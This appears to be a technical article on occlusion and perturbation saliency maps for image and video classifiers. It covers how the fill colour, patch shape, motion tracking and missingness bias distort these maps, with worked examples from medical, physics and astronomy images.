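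In the toy cases, the four combinations of A and B being visible or hidden are equally common. The OR classifier scores 1 whenever A or B is visible, so both regions get a value of 1, while a background pixel that has no effect gets the overall mean of ¾. For the AND classifier, A and B get ½ and the background gets ¼. Both regions stand out from the background by ¼ in each case, so RISE reveals the repeated evidence that a sliding patch misses. But the background is far from zero, so only differences within the map are informative, and a reader who takes a value of 0.75 as a sign of importance will be misled.

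One can also subtract the mean score with A hidden from the mean score with A visible. For two regions this gives ½, the same as the Shapley value. With more regions the two values generally differ, because the Shapley value weights every possible number of visible regions equally, while most random masks show about half the regions.

Random masks work less well when the classifier needs many parts together. If it needs ten regions, and each is visible half the time, only one mask in 1,024 shows them all. The original RISE experiments used 4,000 or 8,000 masks per image, depending on the network, according to the *REVEX* paper on explaining video classifiers (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024). With 4,000 masks, about four would show all ten regions. Hiding half the image can also shift the scores in ways unrelated to the hidden content.

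*RISE* reports that its method outperforms earlier ones on automatic tests and is competitive on a pointing test, which checks whether the map's highest point falls on the object. The automatic tests delete or insert pixels in the order the map ranks them. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced these tests in their current form in the same paper, so the result is useful evidence but needs support from other researchers.

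Gaya-Morey and colleagues argue that removing one region at a time "downplays the complex relationships" between regions. They compared ten methods on three networks and 90 videos. A video version of LIME did best on the deletion and insertion tests. It hides about half the regions at random and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. Its deletion scores were up to 31% lower than those of other methods (lower is better), and its insertion scores were up to 30% higher (higher is better). Video RISE did best on a test that disturbs the less important regions most and measures how far the prediction falls.

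These results fit the idea that hiding several regions together helps, but they don't isolate that effect. Video LIME divided each video into about 200 irregular regions that followed its colours, while the sliding-patch method used 1,183 box positions. The shape of the regions could explain part of the difference in results. No method scored above 53% on the pointing test.

### Superpixels and several sizes at once

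A superpixel is a group of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, so its outline tends to follow the edges of objects. Seo, Oh and Oh (2018), in *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks*, used superpixels of several sizes as patches, dividing each image into 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 of them. At each level they replaced one superpixel at a time with colours resembling the background and recorded the drop in the classifier's score, setting any negative drop to zero. The final map is the average of the five levels.

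One of their photographs shows a Samoyed, a large white dog, beside another dog. When the image is divided into 16 superpixels, each dog happens to be a single superpixel. Erasing the Samoyed lowered the probability of "Samoyed" from 70.63% to 0.01%, while erasing the other dog or the grass had little effect. A square patch could hardly cover all of one dog without also covering part of the other.

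Their maps also support the view that no single patch size suits every image. The Samoyed was clearest with 8 or more regions. A violin took up more of its frame than the Samoyed did, and the coarse levels showed its overall shape while the fine levels showed its details.

Averaging over levels partly solves the problem of repeated evidence. Suppose A and B share a region at the coarse level and lie in separate regions at the fine level. With the OR classifier, both have a drop of 1 at the coarse level and 0 at the fine level, so each averages ½. With the AND classifier, both have a drop of 1 at each level, so each averages 1. The combined map therefore shows both kinds of evidence, with different values, provided that A and B are close enough to share a superpixel.

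The superpixel method needs only 62 covered images for its five levels, and a map took about 5 seconds. Seo and colleagues compare this with the 70 minutes Zintgraf and colleagues needed for VGG. But Seo's group used GoogLeNet, for which Zintgraf's group needed 30 minutes. That comparison is fairer, and it still makes the superpixel method about 360 times faster, though on different hardware.

The evidence that the maps are better is weaker. Seo and colleagues measured how well each map matched the outline of the object in 100 images, each showing one object on a white background. Their method did better overall than the five others they tested. But superpixels follow the outline whatever the classifier does. If a network recognised dogs only by their heads, an accurate map would mark the head and score lower for leaving out the body. Every pixel in a superpixel also gets the same value at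 that level, so the crisp edges in the map come from the segmentation and don't show where the classifier's evidence begins or ends.

### Patches that follow motion

In a video, the simplest patch is a box that stays in one place for several frames. If a diver moves through the picture, the box covers the diver in some frames and the water in others. In *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022) therefore move the patch. They place a grid of points on the first frame and track each one by optical flow, an estimate of where each part of the picture moves between frames. A rectangle around each point then covers roughly the same object throughout. They also combine each patch with the three others whose movements are most similar, so that several parts of a moving person are hidden together.

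On a pointing test with videos of human actions, this raised the share of hits from 0.522 to 0.682 for one network and from 0.597 to 0.747 for another. A hit means that a small circle around the map's highest point touches the box that annotators drew around the person. On the deletion and insertion tests, the gain was smaller. Uchiyama and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better:

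| Method, tested on the UCF101 videos | R3D network | R(2+1)D network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 0.424 | 0.419 |
| One moving patch | 0.482 | 0.488 |
| Four moving patches combined | 0.489 | 0.507 |

Most of the gain comes from the single moving patch, and hiding related parts together adds little. The effect of motion itself is uncertain, because part of the improvement may come from hiding things for longer. A moving patch normally covers its target in every frame, while the fixed box covered only half of the frames. A fairer test would keep the fixed box in place for the whole video.

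The moving patches were also faster. With 196 patches on the first frame, they took 0.73 seconds per video, compared with 4.76 for the fixed box. Uchiyama and colleagues cut this to 0.30 seconds by estimating the drops in score from the gradient instead of running the network on each covered video. This assumes that the score changes linearly as the patch replaces the original pixels. The estimated drop for covering two separate patches together is then always the sum of their individual drops, so the faster version can't detect repeated or jointly needed evidence. It did better on the pointing test (0.763 and 0.789) but worse on the combined scores in the table (0.428 and 0.460).

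Gaya-Morey and colleagues also point out that patches that start on the first frame can't properly follow someone who enters later, and that a cut to another scene breaks the tracking. They add that a patch that lasts for the whole video gives every frame the same importance, so the map can't show which moment was decisive.

### Choosing the next patch from earlier results

With a sliding patch, most runs test places that turn out not to matter. In *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020) use the results so far to choose the next patch. After each run they fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the drop for every untried patch and how uncertain each prediction is. A formula then picks the position and size with the greatest expected improvement on the best result so far, balancing high predictions against high uncertainty.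 The finished map shows the model's predictions, so most of its values are estimated rather than measured.

The search allowed eight patch sizes from 50 to 150 pixels and stopped after 200 runs. Trying every size at every pixel of a 224-pixel image would take 401,408 runs, but few people would search so exhaustively, so this comparison overstates the method's savings. A 32-pixel patch with a stride of 16 needs only 169 runs, though it tests just one size. Fitting the model adds time that grows with the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs makes this step about eight times slower.

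On 500 ImageNet photographs, Mokuwe and colleagues measured what share of each map's total lay inside a box around the object. Their maps scored higher than those from exhaustive search and about as well as those from gradient methods. But their method is meant to approximate exhaustive search with fewer runs, so scoring higher than the search can't mean that it approximated the search more accurately. The method may score higher because it concentrates the map around the strongest drop, which usually lies on the object. If a classifier relied on the background, an accurate map would score badly on this test.

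The search also relies on drops in the class score to guide it. If two Pomeranians are far apart, every patch that covers only one of them may give a drop near zero, and the model then learns nothing about either dog. The largest patch, which hides 45% of the image, might cover both, but the map then can't separate the dogs from whatever lies between them.

Valois and colleagues use fewer patches by placing them mostly where the gradient is large. They apply each patch to 32 altered versions of the image, such as rotated or recoloured ones, and compare the network's internal features with and without the patch. In their tests, 256 patches were enough for good results, but with 32 versions each, this still requires 8,192 runs, and the method needs more memory.

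Averaged over three networks, the method of Valois and colleagues had an overall score of 0.901, compared with 0.880 for an ordinary sliding patch of the same size. The sliding patch was slightly better on insertion (0.549 against 0.539) and deletion (0.328 against 0.331, where lower is better). The whole advantage comes from a third measure, which Valois and colleagues introduced. It counts how many top-ranked pixels the network needs before its internal features nearly match those for the full image. Their method also builds its maps from those features, so this measure probably favours it.

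## Why a patch of one colour misses regions of that colour

A patch of a single colour has no effect on a region that is already that colour, even when the patch's size and position are well chosen. For example, when a black patch lies entirely on the coat of a black dog, it replaces black pixels with black pixels, so the classifier receives the same input and returns the same score. The map shows zero there, even if the classifier relies heavily on the coat.

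### The proof

Suppose every pixel under the patch $P$ already equals the fill, so that $x_i = b$ for every $i$ in $P$. In a colour image, this means that red, green and blue all match. Overwriting these pixels with $b$ changes nothing, the covered image is the original image, and

$$d(P) = f(x) - f(x_{P \leftarrow b}) = f(x) - f(x) = 0$$

The proof assumes only that $f$ always returns the same score for the same image, so it holds for convolutional networks and vision transformers, and for logits, probabilities and log-odds. A zero at such a position is no evidence about the classifier, because any classifier that meets this assumption would produce it.

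The size of the blank area depends on the patch and on how the software draws the map. If a photograph contains a uniformly black square 80 pixels wide, and a black 35-pixel patch moves across it one pixel at a time, the patch fits inside the square at 46 positions in each direction, so the drop is exactly zero at 2,116 positions. If the map places each drop at the centre of its patch, the blank area is 46 pixels wide. If it averages the drops over the pixels they cover, only a core 12 pixels wide is exactly zero, because the pixels around it are also covered by patches that extend past the edge of the square.

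At those outer positions, the patch blackens some of the lighter background next to the dog. This erases part of the dog's outline, and the score may fall. The map then shows a rim around an empty middle. The classifier may well use the outline, but the middle would be empty whether or not it also used the coat, so a reader who concludes from the map that it ignores the coat may be wrong.

A black patch larger than the dark region avoids the exact zeros if the surroundings are lighter. For example, a black patch over a white dog's muzzle leaves the pixels of its black nose unchanged, but it blackens the fur around them, so the nose no longer has a visible shape. Small patches are therefore the most likely to miss regions of their own colour, although they otherwise locate evidence most precisely.

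### How the drop shrinks as the colours get closer

Few regions in a real photograph match the fill exactly. A shadow may have a brightness of 0.03 on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A linear score shows what happens in such cases. Let the score be a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixel values:

$$f(x) = a + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Covering the patch replaces each $x_i$ in it with $b$. Everything outside the patch cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

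$$d(P) = \sum_{i \in P} w_i\,(x_i - b)$$

If the whole region has one brightness $v$ and its weights add up to $W$, the drop becomes $W(v-b)$, where $b$ is the brightness of the fill. Halving the difference in brightness halves the drop, and if the region and the fill have the same brightness, the drop is zero, however large $W$ is.

Consider an image with just two regions, where $x_1$ is the brightness of region 1 and $x_2$ that of region 2:

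$$f(x) = 3 - 4x_1 + 2x_2$$

Region 1 is black and region 2 is white, so $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ and the score is 5. White fill over region 1 changes the score to 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, a drop of 4. Black fill over region 2 changes it to 3, a drop of 2. The other drops follow in the same way:

| Fill | Drop for region 1 (black) | Drop for region 2 (white) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 2 |
| White (1) | 4 | 0 |
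| Mid-grey (0.5) | 2 | 1 |

Only region 2 seems to matter with black fill, and only region 1 with white fill. Each drop correctly measures the effect of turning a region that colour. But people usually read a map as a ranking of regions, and here the ranking reverses when the fill changes.

Mid-grey fill ranks the two regions in the order of their weights, 4 and 2, only because it is equally far from both in brightness. A third region with a brightness of 0.5 and a weight of 6 would have a drop of 3 with black fill, −3 with white fill and 0 with mid-grey. Mid-grey would therefore miss the region with the largest weight, even though it worked best for the first two.

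Using both black and white fill solves the problem as long as the two maps stay separate. No region can match both colours, so at least one of the patches changes it. In the linear case, averaging the maps brings the problem back. The drop is $W(v-0)$ for black fill and $W(v-1)$ for white, and their average, $W(v-0.5)$, is the drop for mid-grey fill, which misses mid-grey regions. Taking whichever drop is larger in absolute size avoids this cancellation.

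### Why real classifiers don't follow the formula

Occluding a region with its own colour leaves the score unchanged for every classifier, but the change shrinks in proportion to the colour difference only for linear scores. Softmax alone breaks this proportionality. Suppose the score of 5 in the example is the log-odds of a class, which corresponds to a probability of 0.993. White fill over region 1 lowers the log-odds to 1 and the probability to 0.731, a drop of 0.262. Mid-grey fill lowers the log-odds to 3 and the probability to 0.953, a drop of 0.041. Mid-grey is half as far from black as white is, but the drop in probability is less than a sixth as large.

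Other classifiers depart from the formula in different ways. A hypothetical classifier might return 1 if a region is darker than 0.3 and 0 otherwise. If the region is black, any fill darker than 0.3 gives a drop of 0 and any lighter fill gives a drop of 1, so the map misses the region for a whole range of fill colours. Another classifier might have the score $(2x-1)^2$, which is 1 for black or white and 0 for mid-grey. Covering a black region with white would then change the pixels as much as possible, but the drop would still be 0.

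*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) gives a general account of these differences by splitting the drop for a patch into separate terms. Write $\Delta_i = x_i - b$ for the distance between a pixel and the fill. For a smooth score, expanding around the covered image gives

$$d(P) = \sum_{i \in P} g_i \Delta_i + \sum_{i \in P} \tfrac{1}{2} h_{ii} \Delta_i^2 + \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in P}} h_{ij} \Delta_i \Delta_j + \dots$$

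Here $g_i$ is the slope of the score with respect to pixel $i$, and the $h$ terms measure how those slopes change. The first sum is the linear formula again, the second contains the curved response to single pixels, and the third contains the joint effects of pairs. Every term contains at least one $\Delta$, so they are all zero when the region matches the fill. When the region nearly matches, the first sum usually dominates, and the drop shrinks roughly in proportion to the difference between the region and the fill. When the difference is larger, the other terms can enlarge the drop, cancel it or change its sign.

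An experiment in *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) suggests that real classifiers respond less to a fill that resembles what it covers. It compared eight ways of colouring hidden superpixels: white, black, red, green, blue, pink, a random colour for each superpixel, and each superpixel's own average colour. As more superpixels were covered, the probability of the image's top class moved away from its original value, but the average colour had a weaker effect than any of the fixed colours. The gap widened when the image was divided into more superpixels, because smaller superpixels are more uniform and so closer to their average colour. Random colours did not have this weakness.

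The experiment can't show how much of the difference arises because a patch misses regions of its own colour. Blocks of pure red or blue also make an image look strange, which may change the probability by itself. But the widening gap is what we would expect from this effect, since the fill changes only in how far its colour is from that of the pixels underneath.

One simple precaution is to record how much each patch changed the image, for example as the average distance between the pixels and the fill:

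$$c(P) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{i \in P} |x_i - b|$$

where $|P|$ is the number of pixels in the patch. This takes no extra runs of the classifier. If $c(P)$ is large and the drop is small, the classifier really did tolerate that change. If both are small, the patch hardly tested the region, and a different fill is needed. Dividing the drop by $c(P)$ would recover the size of the weights in the two-region example, except where it means dividing zero by zero. For a nonlinear classifier there is no such justification, and the division would magnify tiny drops in nearly matching regions.

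### The killer whale and the blood sugar reading

The best-known demonstration of colour blindness concerns a different attribution method. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, studied integrated gradients, which starts from a baseline image, often all black, and fades it gradually into the real image. Along the way the method adds up the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel. The value for pixel $i$ is

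$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $x'$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ runs from 0, the baseline, to 1, the real image. The factor in front is zero whenever a pixel equals its baseline, so that pixel gets no importance whatever the integral is.

Sturmfels and colleagues applied the method to Inception V4, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The network classified a photograph of a killer whale correctly with high confidence, but the map made with a black baseline did not highlight the black parts of the animal. The same problem occurs with other colours. In an interactive version of the experiment, readers can pick a different baseline colour from a segmented image, and the pixels of that colour lose their importance.

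Their other example is a model that predicts a patient's risk from medical measurements, including blood sugar. The model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0 and the baseline is also 0, blood sugar gets an importance of 0, even though such a reading would be fatal and is why the model predicts a high risk. The zero in the baseline was supposed to mean "no information", but the model treats it as a measurement.

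*XRAI* (2019) reports the same effect in a photograph of a black beetle. With a black baseline, integrated gradients left out the centre of the beetle and marked the bright background. The paper's remedy is to combine a black baseline with a white one, because a pixel's distances from black and white always add up to 1. But integrated gradients produces signed values, which can cancel when the maps are added. For a linear score, the sum is $w_i(2x_i - 1)$, which is zero for mid-grey, just as in the averaged occlusion maps. Real networks are not linear, and the slopes along the path from black can differ from those along the path from white, so the cancellation is seldom exact. Combining the baselines clearly helps with black and white objects, but the map may still miss grey ones.

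Occlusion also gives a score of exactly zero to a region that is the same colour as the patch. The score is zero because covering the region leaves the image unchanged, not because anything is multiplied by a distance of zero.

Integrated gradients gives no importance to any pixel that matches its baseline. With a black baseline, a black pupil in a light eye gets none, even if it is only a few pixels wide. An occlusion map assigns one drop in the classifier's score to the whole patch, so when a black patch covers both the pupil and some of the white of the eye, the drop counts towards the pupil too. Occlusion is certain to show no drop only when everything under the patch matches the fill.

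Integrated gradients also spreads the error to other pixels, because it divides a fixed total among them, equal to the score of the real image minus the score of the baseline. If black pixels get none of it, the values of the other pixels must still add up to that total, which may be why the beetle's background looked important. With occlusion, the software measures each drop separately, so a missed region stays blank and doesn't change the drop anywhere else. It can still change how the map looks, because many programs scale the colours to the largest value. If the missing drop would have been the largest, a less important region becomes the brightest spot.

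### Zero before and after preprocessing

A fill of zero can be black or grey, depending on whether the program applies it before or after subtracting the dataset's average pixel value. Software usually also divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the values vary. Suppose the average brightness is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.22. A raw value $x$ then becomes

$$\frac{x - 0.45}{0.22}$$

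Preprocessing maps black to −2.05, a medium grey of 0.45 to 0, and white to 2.5. A patch filled with zeros before preprocessing is therefore black, and the resulting map misses shadows. If the zeros are filled in after preprocessing, the patch is medium grey, and the map misses overcast skies, concrete and anything else of about that shade.

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point out this drawback of their own zero fill. Their images are normalised, so setting a pixel to zero gives it the dataset's average value, and a pixel already close to the average barely changes. They also use random fills between 0 and 1. If they draw these values in the same normalised space, as their description suggests, the fills range only from average brightness to one standard deviation above it.

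Published descriptions of occlusion often mix the two meanings. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) describes Zeiler and Fergus's patch as grey, then defines its own version of the method with a fill of zero. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) avoids the ambiguity by specifying a grey image before preprocessing. *A Deep Diagnostic Framework Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Clustering*, a study of polyp images, gives the exact fill value, 128 in all three channels on a scale from 0 to 255. Its stated reason for choosing grey is that most earlier research used it, which helps with comparing results but doesn't establish that grey suits pictures of polyps.

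Mid-grey can differ from a dataset's average colour. With the average and standard deviation above, a raw value of 128 becomes about 0.24 after preprocessing, slightly lighter than the average. The difference is small for most photographs but matters for datasets that are mostly dark. In MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black, most pixels are background, so the average colour is close to black. A patch of that colour misses much the same regions as a black patch, while a mid-grey patch adds a visible square.

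To reproduce a map, a reader therefore needs to know either the patch's colour on the raw pixel scale, or its numerical value and the preprocessing stage at which it is applied. "We set the patch to zero" is not enough because it omits the stage.

### Data in which the fill's value is common

Pure black is fairly rare in holiday photographs, but it covers most of the frame in many scientific and medical images because the lowest pixel value represents air, empty sky or a sensor that recorded nothing.

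Brain scans are a typical case. The head lies in the middle of a black background, so a black patch in a corner changes nothing. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) black out randomly chosen patches of such scans and note that they choose them regardless of content, so some were already black. Blacking out half of the patches may therefore hide much less than half of the visible brain.

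Dark structures inside the head are a bigger concern than blank corners, where nobody expects evidence. *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* moved a cube of 3 by 3 by 3 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) through the whole brain volume and set each cube to zero. On T1-weighted scans, a common type of MRI, the fluid-filled cavities in the brain are dark, and they widen as the surrounding tissue shrinks, which happens in many forms of dementia. A cube this small fits easily inside a cavity, and if zero stands for black on such a scan, setting the cube to zero there changes very little. The study averaged its maps over 100 test subjects, which reduces random noise but can't restore evidence that the same fill misses in every subject.

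In CT scans, what a zero represents depends on the scale. Raw CT values are in Hounsfield units, where water is 0 and air is about −1,000. On this scale, a patch of zeros matches fluid and nearly matches soft tissue, so covering them barely changes the image, but the patch stands out clearly against the air in the lungs. If software has rescaled the image so that its lowest value is 0, the patch matches air instead. *Predicting 2-year time to progression in diffuse large B cell lymphoma* replaced blocks of 5 by 5 by 5 voxels with zeros in whole-body scans that combine CT with PET, which shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. What a block hides in the CT channel depends on the scale, but in the PET channel zero means no tracer. Lymphoma usually takes up a lot of tracer, so covering a tumour with zeros should change the PET image substantially.

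In radar images of floods, open water looks dark because its smooth surface reflects the radar pulse away from the satellite, and this darkness is the main sign of a flood. An occlusion map made with a very dark patch would therefore miss the water the classifier is supposed to find. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a comparison of fills for flood detection, warns that constant baselines in general can give low importance values to regions that match them, even when those regions are important. It also repeats an argument from earlier work in the geosciences that researchers there often overlook the choice of baseline and should fit it to their question.

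### When a zero is the right answer

Colour blindness can reasonably be defended when the patch's value stands for "nothing there", because a region with that value then has nothing to remove and the map should leave it blank. For example, a map of recorded particles should not highlight places where the detector recorded none. Sturmfels and colleagues note that the inventors of integrated gradients knew about this blindness and treated it as part of what a baseline means.

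Aurisano and Whitehead (2022), in *End-to-end analysis using image classification*, describe an occlusion test on the network that sorts neutrino interactions for the NOvA experiment. Each image shows the energy left behind in the detector, and many of its pixels are empty. The test sets squares of 5 by 5 pixels to zero, the value the detector would record if no particle had passed. The image they show contains an electron and several other particles, and the score for "electron neutrino" fell only when the square covered the start of the electron's shower, the spray of particles that an electron sets off. The occlusion map is correctly blank in the empty parts of this image because there were no particles there to remove.

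The defence fails when the emptiness is itself evidence. Aurisano and Whitehead explain that the start of the shower is so informative because an electron leaves a track before its shower begins, while a photon is invisible until it turns into a pair of charged particles, so its shower starts after a gap. A classifier could use that gap to reject the label "electron neutrino", as a human expert would. But a zero patch over the gap replaces zeros with zeros, so the score does not drop. A researcher would have to draw a track in the gap to find out whether the classifier uses it.

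The same problem occurs with handwritten digits. A 3 differs from an 8 mainly in being open on the left. If the 3 is white on a black background, a black patch over the opening changes no pixels, so the map shows no sensitivity there. A white patch closes the opening and makes the digit look more like an 8, so the score for 3 should fall. Both results are correct, but only the white patch tests whether the score depends on the opening.

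Zero can mean "we don't know what is here" or "we looked, and there is nothing here", and the classifier receives the same number for both. The two meanings lead to different questions. A fill of "nothing there" is suitable for testing which of the recorded things the score depends on, but testing whether the score depends on the absence of something requires a fill that puts something there.

A study of gravitational lenses shows how easily this affects a conclusion. A massive galaxy can bend light from a galaxy behind it into arcs or a ring. In *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2021) tested two networks that detect these shapes by setting thin rings of pixels to zero at different distances from the centre of each image. For images of lenses, accuracy fell to about 75% when the hidden ring lay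 between 1.3 and 2.1 arcseconds from the centre, where the bent light usually appears. For galaxies that were not lenses, hiding a ring made no difference at any distance.

Jacobs and colleagues take the second result to confirm that the networks learned to look for light from the background galaxy. The first result supports this well, but the second adds less than it seems to, because the sky around an ordinary galaxy is already dark. A network that relied heavily on that darkness to rule out a lens would have given the same flat result. It isn't clear whether they set the pixels to zero before or after normalising the images, but the patch was probably about as dark as the sky either way, because most of each image is sky and its average brightness is likely to be close to the sky's. Adding a faint ring of light to ordinary galaxies would be a stronger test.

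The networks still classified an ordinary galaxy as "not a lens" when a large disk hid its bright centre. A match between the colours of the patch and the region can't explain this, because covering the centre changes the image a great deal. The classification is sensible, since an image with no galaxy at its centre doesn't show a lens either. For a class defined by the absence of something, removing light can only add to the evidence, so a patch of dark sky will rarely produce a positive drop anywhere.

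### Black and white baselines on medical images

If a patch's blindness to its own colour matters in practice, black should work well for bright abnormalities and white for dark ones. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reports relevant numerical results for integrated gradients. These apply to occlusion only indirectly, but both methods give a score of exactly zero to a region that already matches the baseline or patch colour.

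One study compared baselines on three kinds of medical image. The brain scans contained tumours that mostly appear bright because of a contrast agent. The chest X-rays contained cases of pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall can show up as a dark region. The third kind came from manometry, which measures pressure in the oesophagus during swallowing and plots it as an image. Several disorders in that dataset consist of weak or missing pressure.

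Geiger and colleagues scored each map by comparing it with an outline of the diseased region. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen pixel inside the outline has a higher value than a randomly chosen one outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Baseline | Brain MRI (bright tumour) | Chest X-ray (dark air) | Manometry (missing pressure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (all zeros) | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
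| White (all ones) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Artificial healthy version of the image | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The brain scans clearly fit the prediction, as black does much better than white. On the X-rays, white does better than black, but by only 0.01. On the manometry images, black does slightly better than white, even though the evidence is a low value, which a black baseline should miss.

A white baseline no longer misses the gap, but it also marks much of the background, probably because it is sensitive to low pressure everywhere, including places and moments where low pressure is normal. The share of the map that falls outside the outline is 0.88 for white and 0.85 for black. It falls to 0.73 when the baseline is a healthy version of the image, produced by a generative model, which differs from the original mainly where pressure should have been. So the fill sometimes has to resemble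 what could plausibly have been there, as well as differ from the region in colour.

This idea had limits on the X-rays, where the healthy version scored lower than plain black or white. Geiger and colleagues report that their generative model sometimes failed to produce realistic X-rays. Like the earlier comparisons with object boxes and outlines, their score also penalises an accurate map if the classifier uses signs elsewhere in the image. The results are best read as support, on the brain scans, for the claim that a patch misses regions of its own colour, and as a reason not to assume that a white patch will reveal every dark abnormality.

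### When the patch adds evidence

The opposite error can also occur, where a patch changes the score for reasons that have little to do with what it covered. A black rectangle on a living-room wall may look like a switched-off television. If the class is "television", the score rises when the patch covers bare wall, so the drop is negative. The map then marks the wall as evidence against a television, although the wall was irrelevant and the score rose because the patch looked like a television.

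The neutrino images have a subtler version of this problem. A zero square over the first part of the electron's track removes that part and creates a gap in front of the shower, which is the mark of a photon. Both changes lower the "electron neutrino" score. The map correctly marks this part of the image as important, but the drop may overstate how much the track alone contributed. A map for a class that involves photons could show a negative value there, because the gap is evidence for that class.

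Sridhar and colleagues show a brain scan in which blacking out regions away from a tumour changes the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy", although the tumour remains visible. They hide many regions at once, so a single small patch should have a weaker effect. Still, a map for "healthy" made with such a classifier could have negative values in ordinary tissue, because black areas raise the "healthy" score.

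Repeating the map with another colour helps identify such cases, but the sign of the drop can depend on the fill colour. For a linear score and a uniform region, the drop is $Wv$ with black fill and $W(v-1)$ with white fill. If the region is neither black nor white, the two drops have opposite signs, so one map shows the region as evidence against the class even though the region and the classifier are the same in both. This happens with the third region in the earlier example, which has drops of 3 and −3.

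When black and white both give a positive drop, the score can't be a simple linear function of the region's brightness. The classifier probably relies on something that both patches destroy, such as a texture or a shape. If both drops are negative, the region may be evidence against the class, or the classifier may be responding to the sharp-edged square itself. Changing the colour can't separate these explanations, because every plain square has the same edges.

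## How a covered image misleads the classifier

A patch that contrasts with its surroundings avoids false zeros, but it adds a conspicuous object to the picture. Few of the photographs an ImageNet classifier learned from contain a flat grey square with sharp edges, so the covered image is out of distribution. The classifier still returns a score for it, and nothing indicates that this score is less reliable than any other.

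The drop therefore mixes two effects. Write $x_{\bar P}$ for the pixels outside the patch and $F$ for the ideal function from the first section, which uses only those pixels. Then

$$d(P) = \bigl[f(x) - F(x_{\bar P})\bigr] + \bigl[F(x_{\bar P}) - f(x_{P \leftarrow b})\bigr]$$

When a patch covers part of an image, the classifier's score changes both because the covered content is lost and because the classifier reacts to the patch's fill. Suppose the score falls from 0.90 to 0.60, but a classifier that could ignore the covered region would have returned 0.75. Half of the 0.30 drop then comes from the fill. An ordinary convolutional network gives only the 0.90 and the 0.60, so the sensitivity map can't separate the two effects.

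The classifier's reaction to the fill does little harm if it is the same everywhere. If the fill itself lowers the score by 0.10 wherever the square lies, every value in the map is 0.10 too high, but the regions keep their order. When the effect varies, the order can change. For example, suppose the fill lowers the score by 0.05 on a lawn and by 0.40 on a brick wall, where the square happens to look like a window. The map may then rank the wall above the dog.

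### Measuring the shift in predictions

Jain and colleagues coined the term missingness bias for a systematic shift in a classifier's predictions caused by the way removed regions are represented. The shift is systematic in that it repeatedly favours the same few classes, whereas random errors would scatter over all of them.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias over a whole collection of images. They run the classifier on the clean images and note how often it predicts each class, which gives a frequency $p_c$ for class *c*. Then they cover random parts of the images and count again, which gives $q_c$. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the second set of frequencies from the first:

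$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Take 100 brain scans, of which a classifier labels 50 "tumour" and 50 "healthy". After covering, it labels 20 "tumour" and 80 "healthy". The divergence is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193$$

It would be 0 if the frequencies had stayed the same, and about 0.007 if they had moved only to 56 and 44.

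A value of 0 doesn't guarantee sound predictions, though. If covering turns 20 "tumour" labels into "healthy" and 20 "healthy" labels into "tumour", 40 predictions change but the class frequencies stay at 50 and 50. The measure also counts only the top class, so it misses a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.60, which an occlusion map would record.

A positive value does not always mean bias either. If 60% of the scans in a collection are healthy and every scan is completely covered, a perfect classifier has no image evidence and should label every scan healthy, the more common class. The divergence is then ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, although no better answer exists. The more of the image the researcher covers, the more of the measured shift may be a reasonable response to lost evidence.

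### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues studied the bias with 10,000 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They divided each photograph into 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. For comparison, they used ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, and deleted its tokens instead of blacking out pixels.

On clean photographs, ResNet-50's predictions were spread roughly evenly over the classes. As black tiles covered more of the image, the predictions became concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. These classes match the squares rather than the photographed subject, since a photograph with black squares scattered over it looks a bit like a crossword. ViT-S's predictions stayed evenly spread.

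ResNet-50 misclassified one photograph, of a flatworm, whichever tiles were missing. Its answers included "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". ViT-S answered "flatworm" in every case but one, when it answered "sea slug", a reasonable guess from part of a flatworm.

The order of removal helps to separate the two effects behind the drop. Jain and colleagues removed tiles at random, most salient first, or least salient first, using a saliency map of ResNet-50 as a rough guide to the foreground. If losing content were the main problem, removing unimportant background should leave the prediction unchanged until many tiles are gone. ResNet-50's predictions changed rapidly in all three orders, though not equally fast, while ViT-S kept its original predictions even with large parts of the image gone. The saliency map is only a heuristic, and some background tiles may have carried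 real evidence, but losing that evidence can hardly explain a drift towards predicting mazes.

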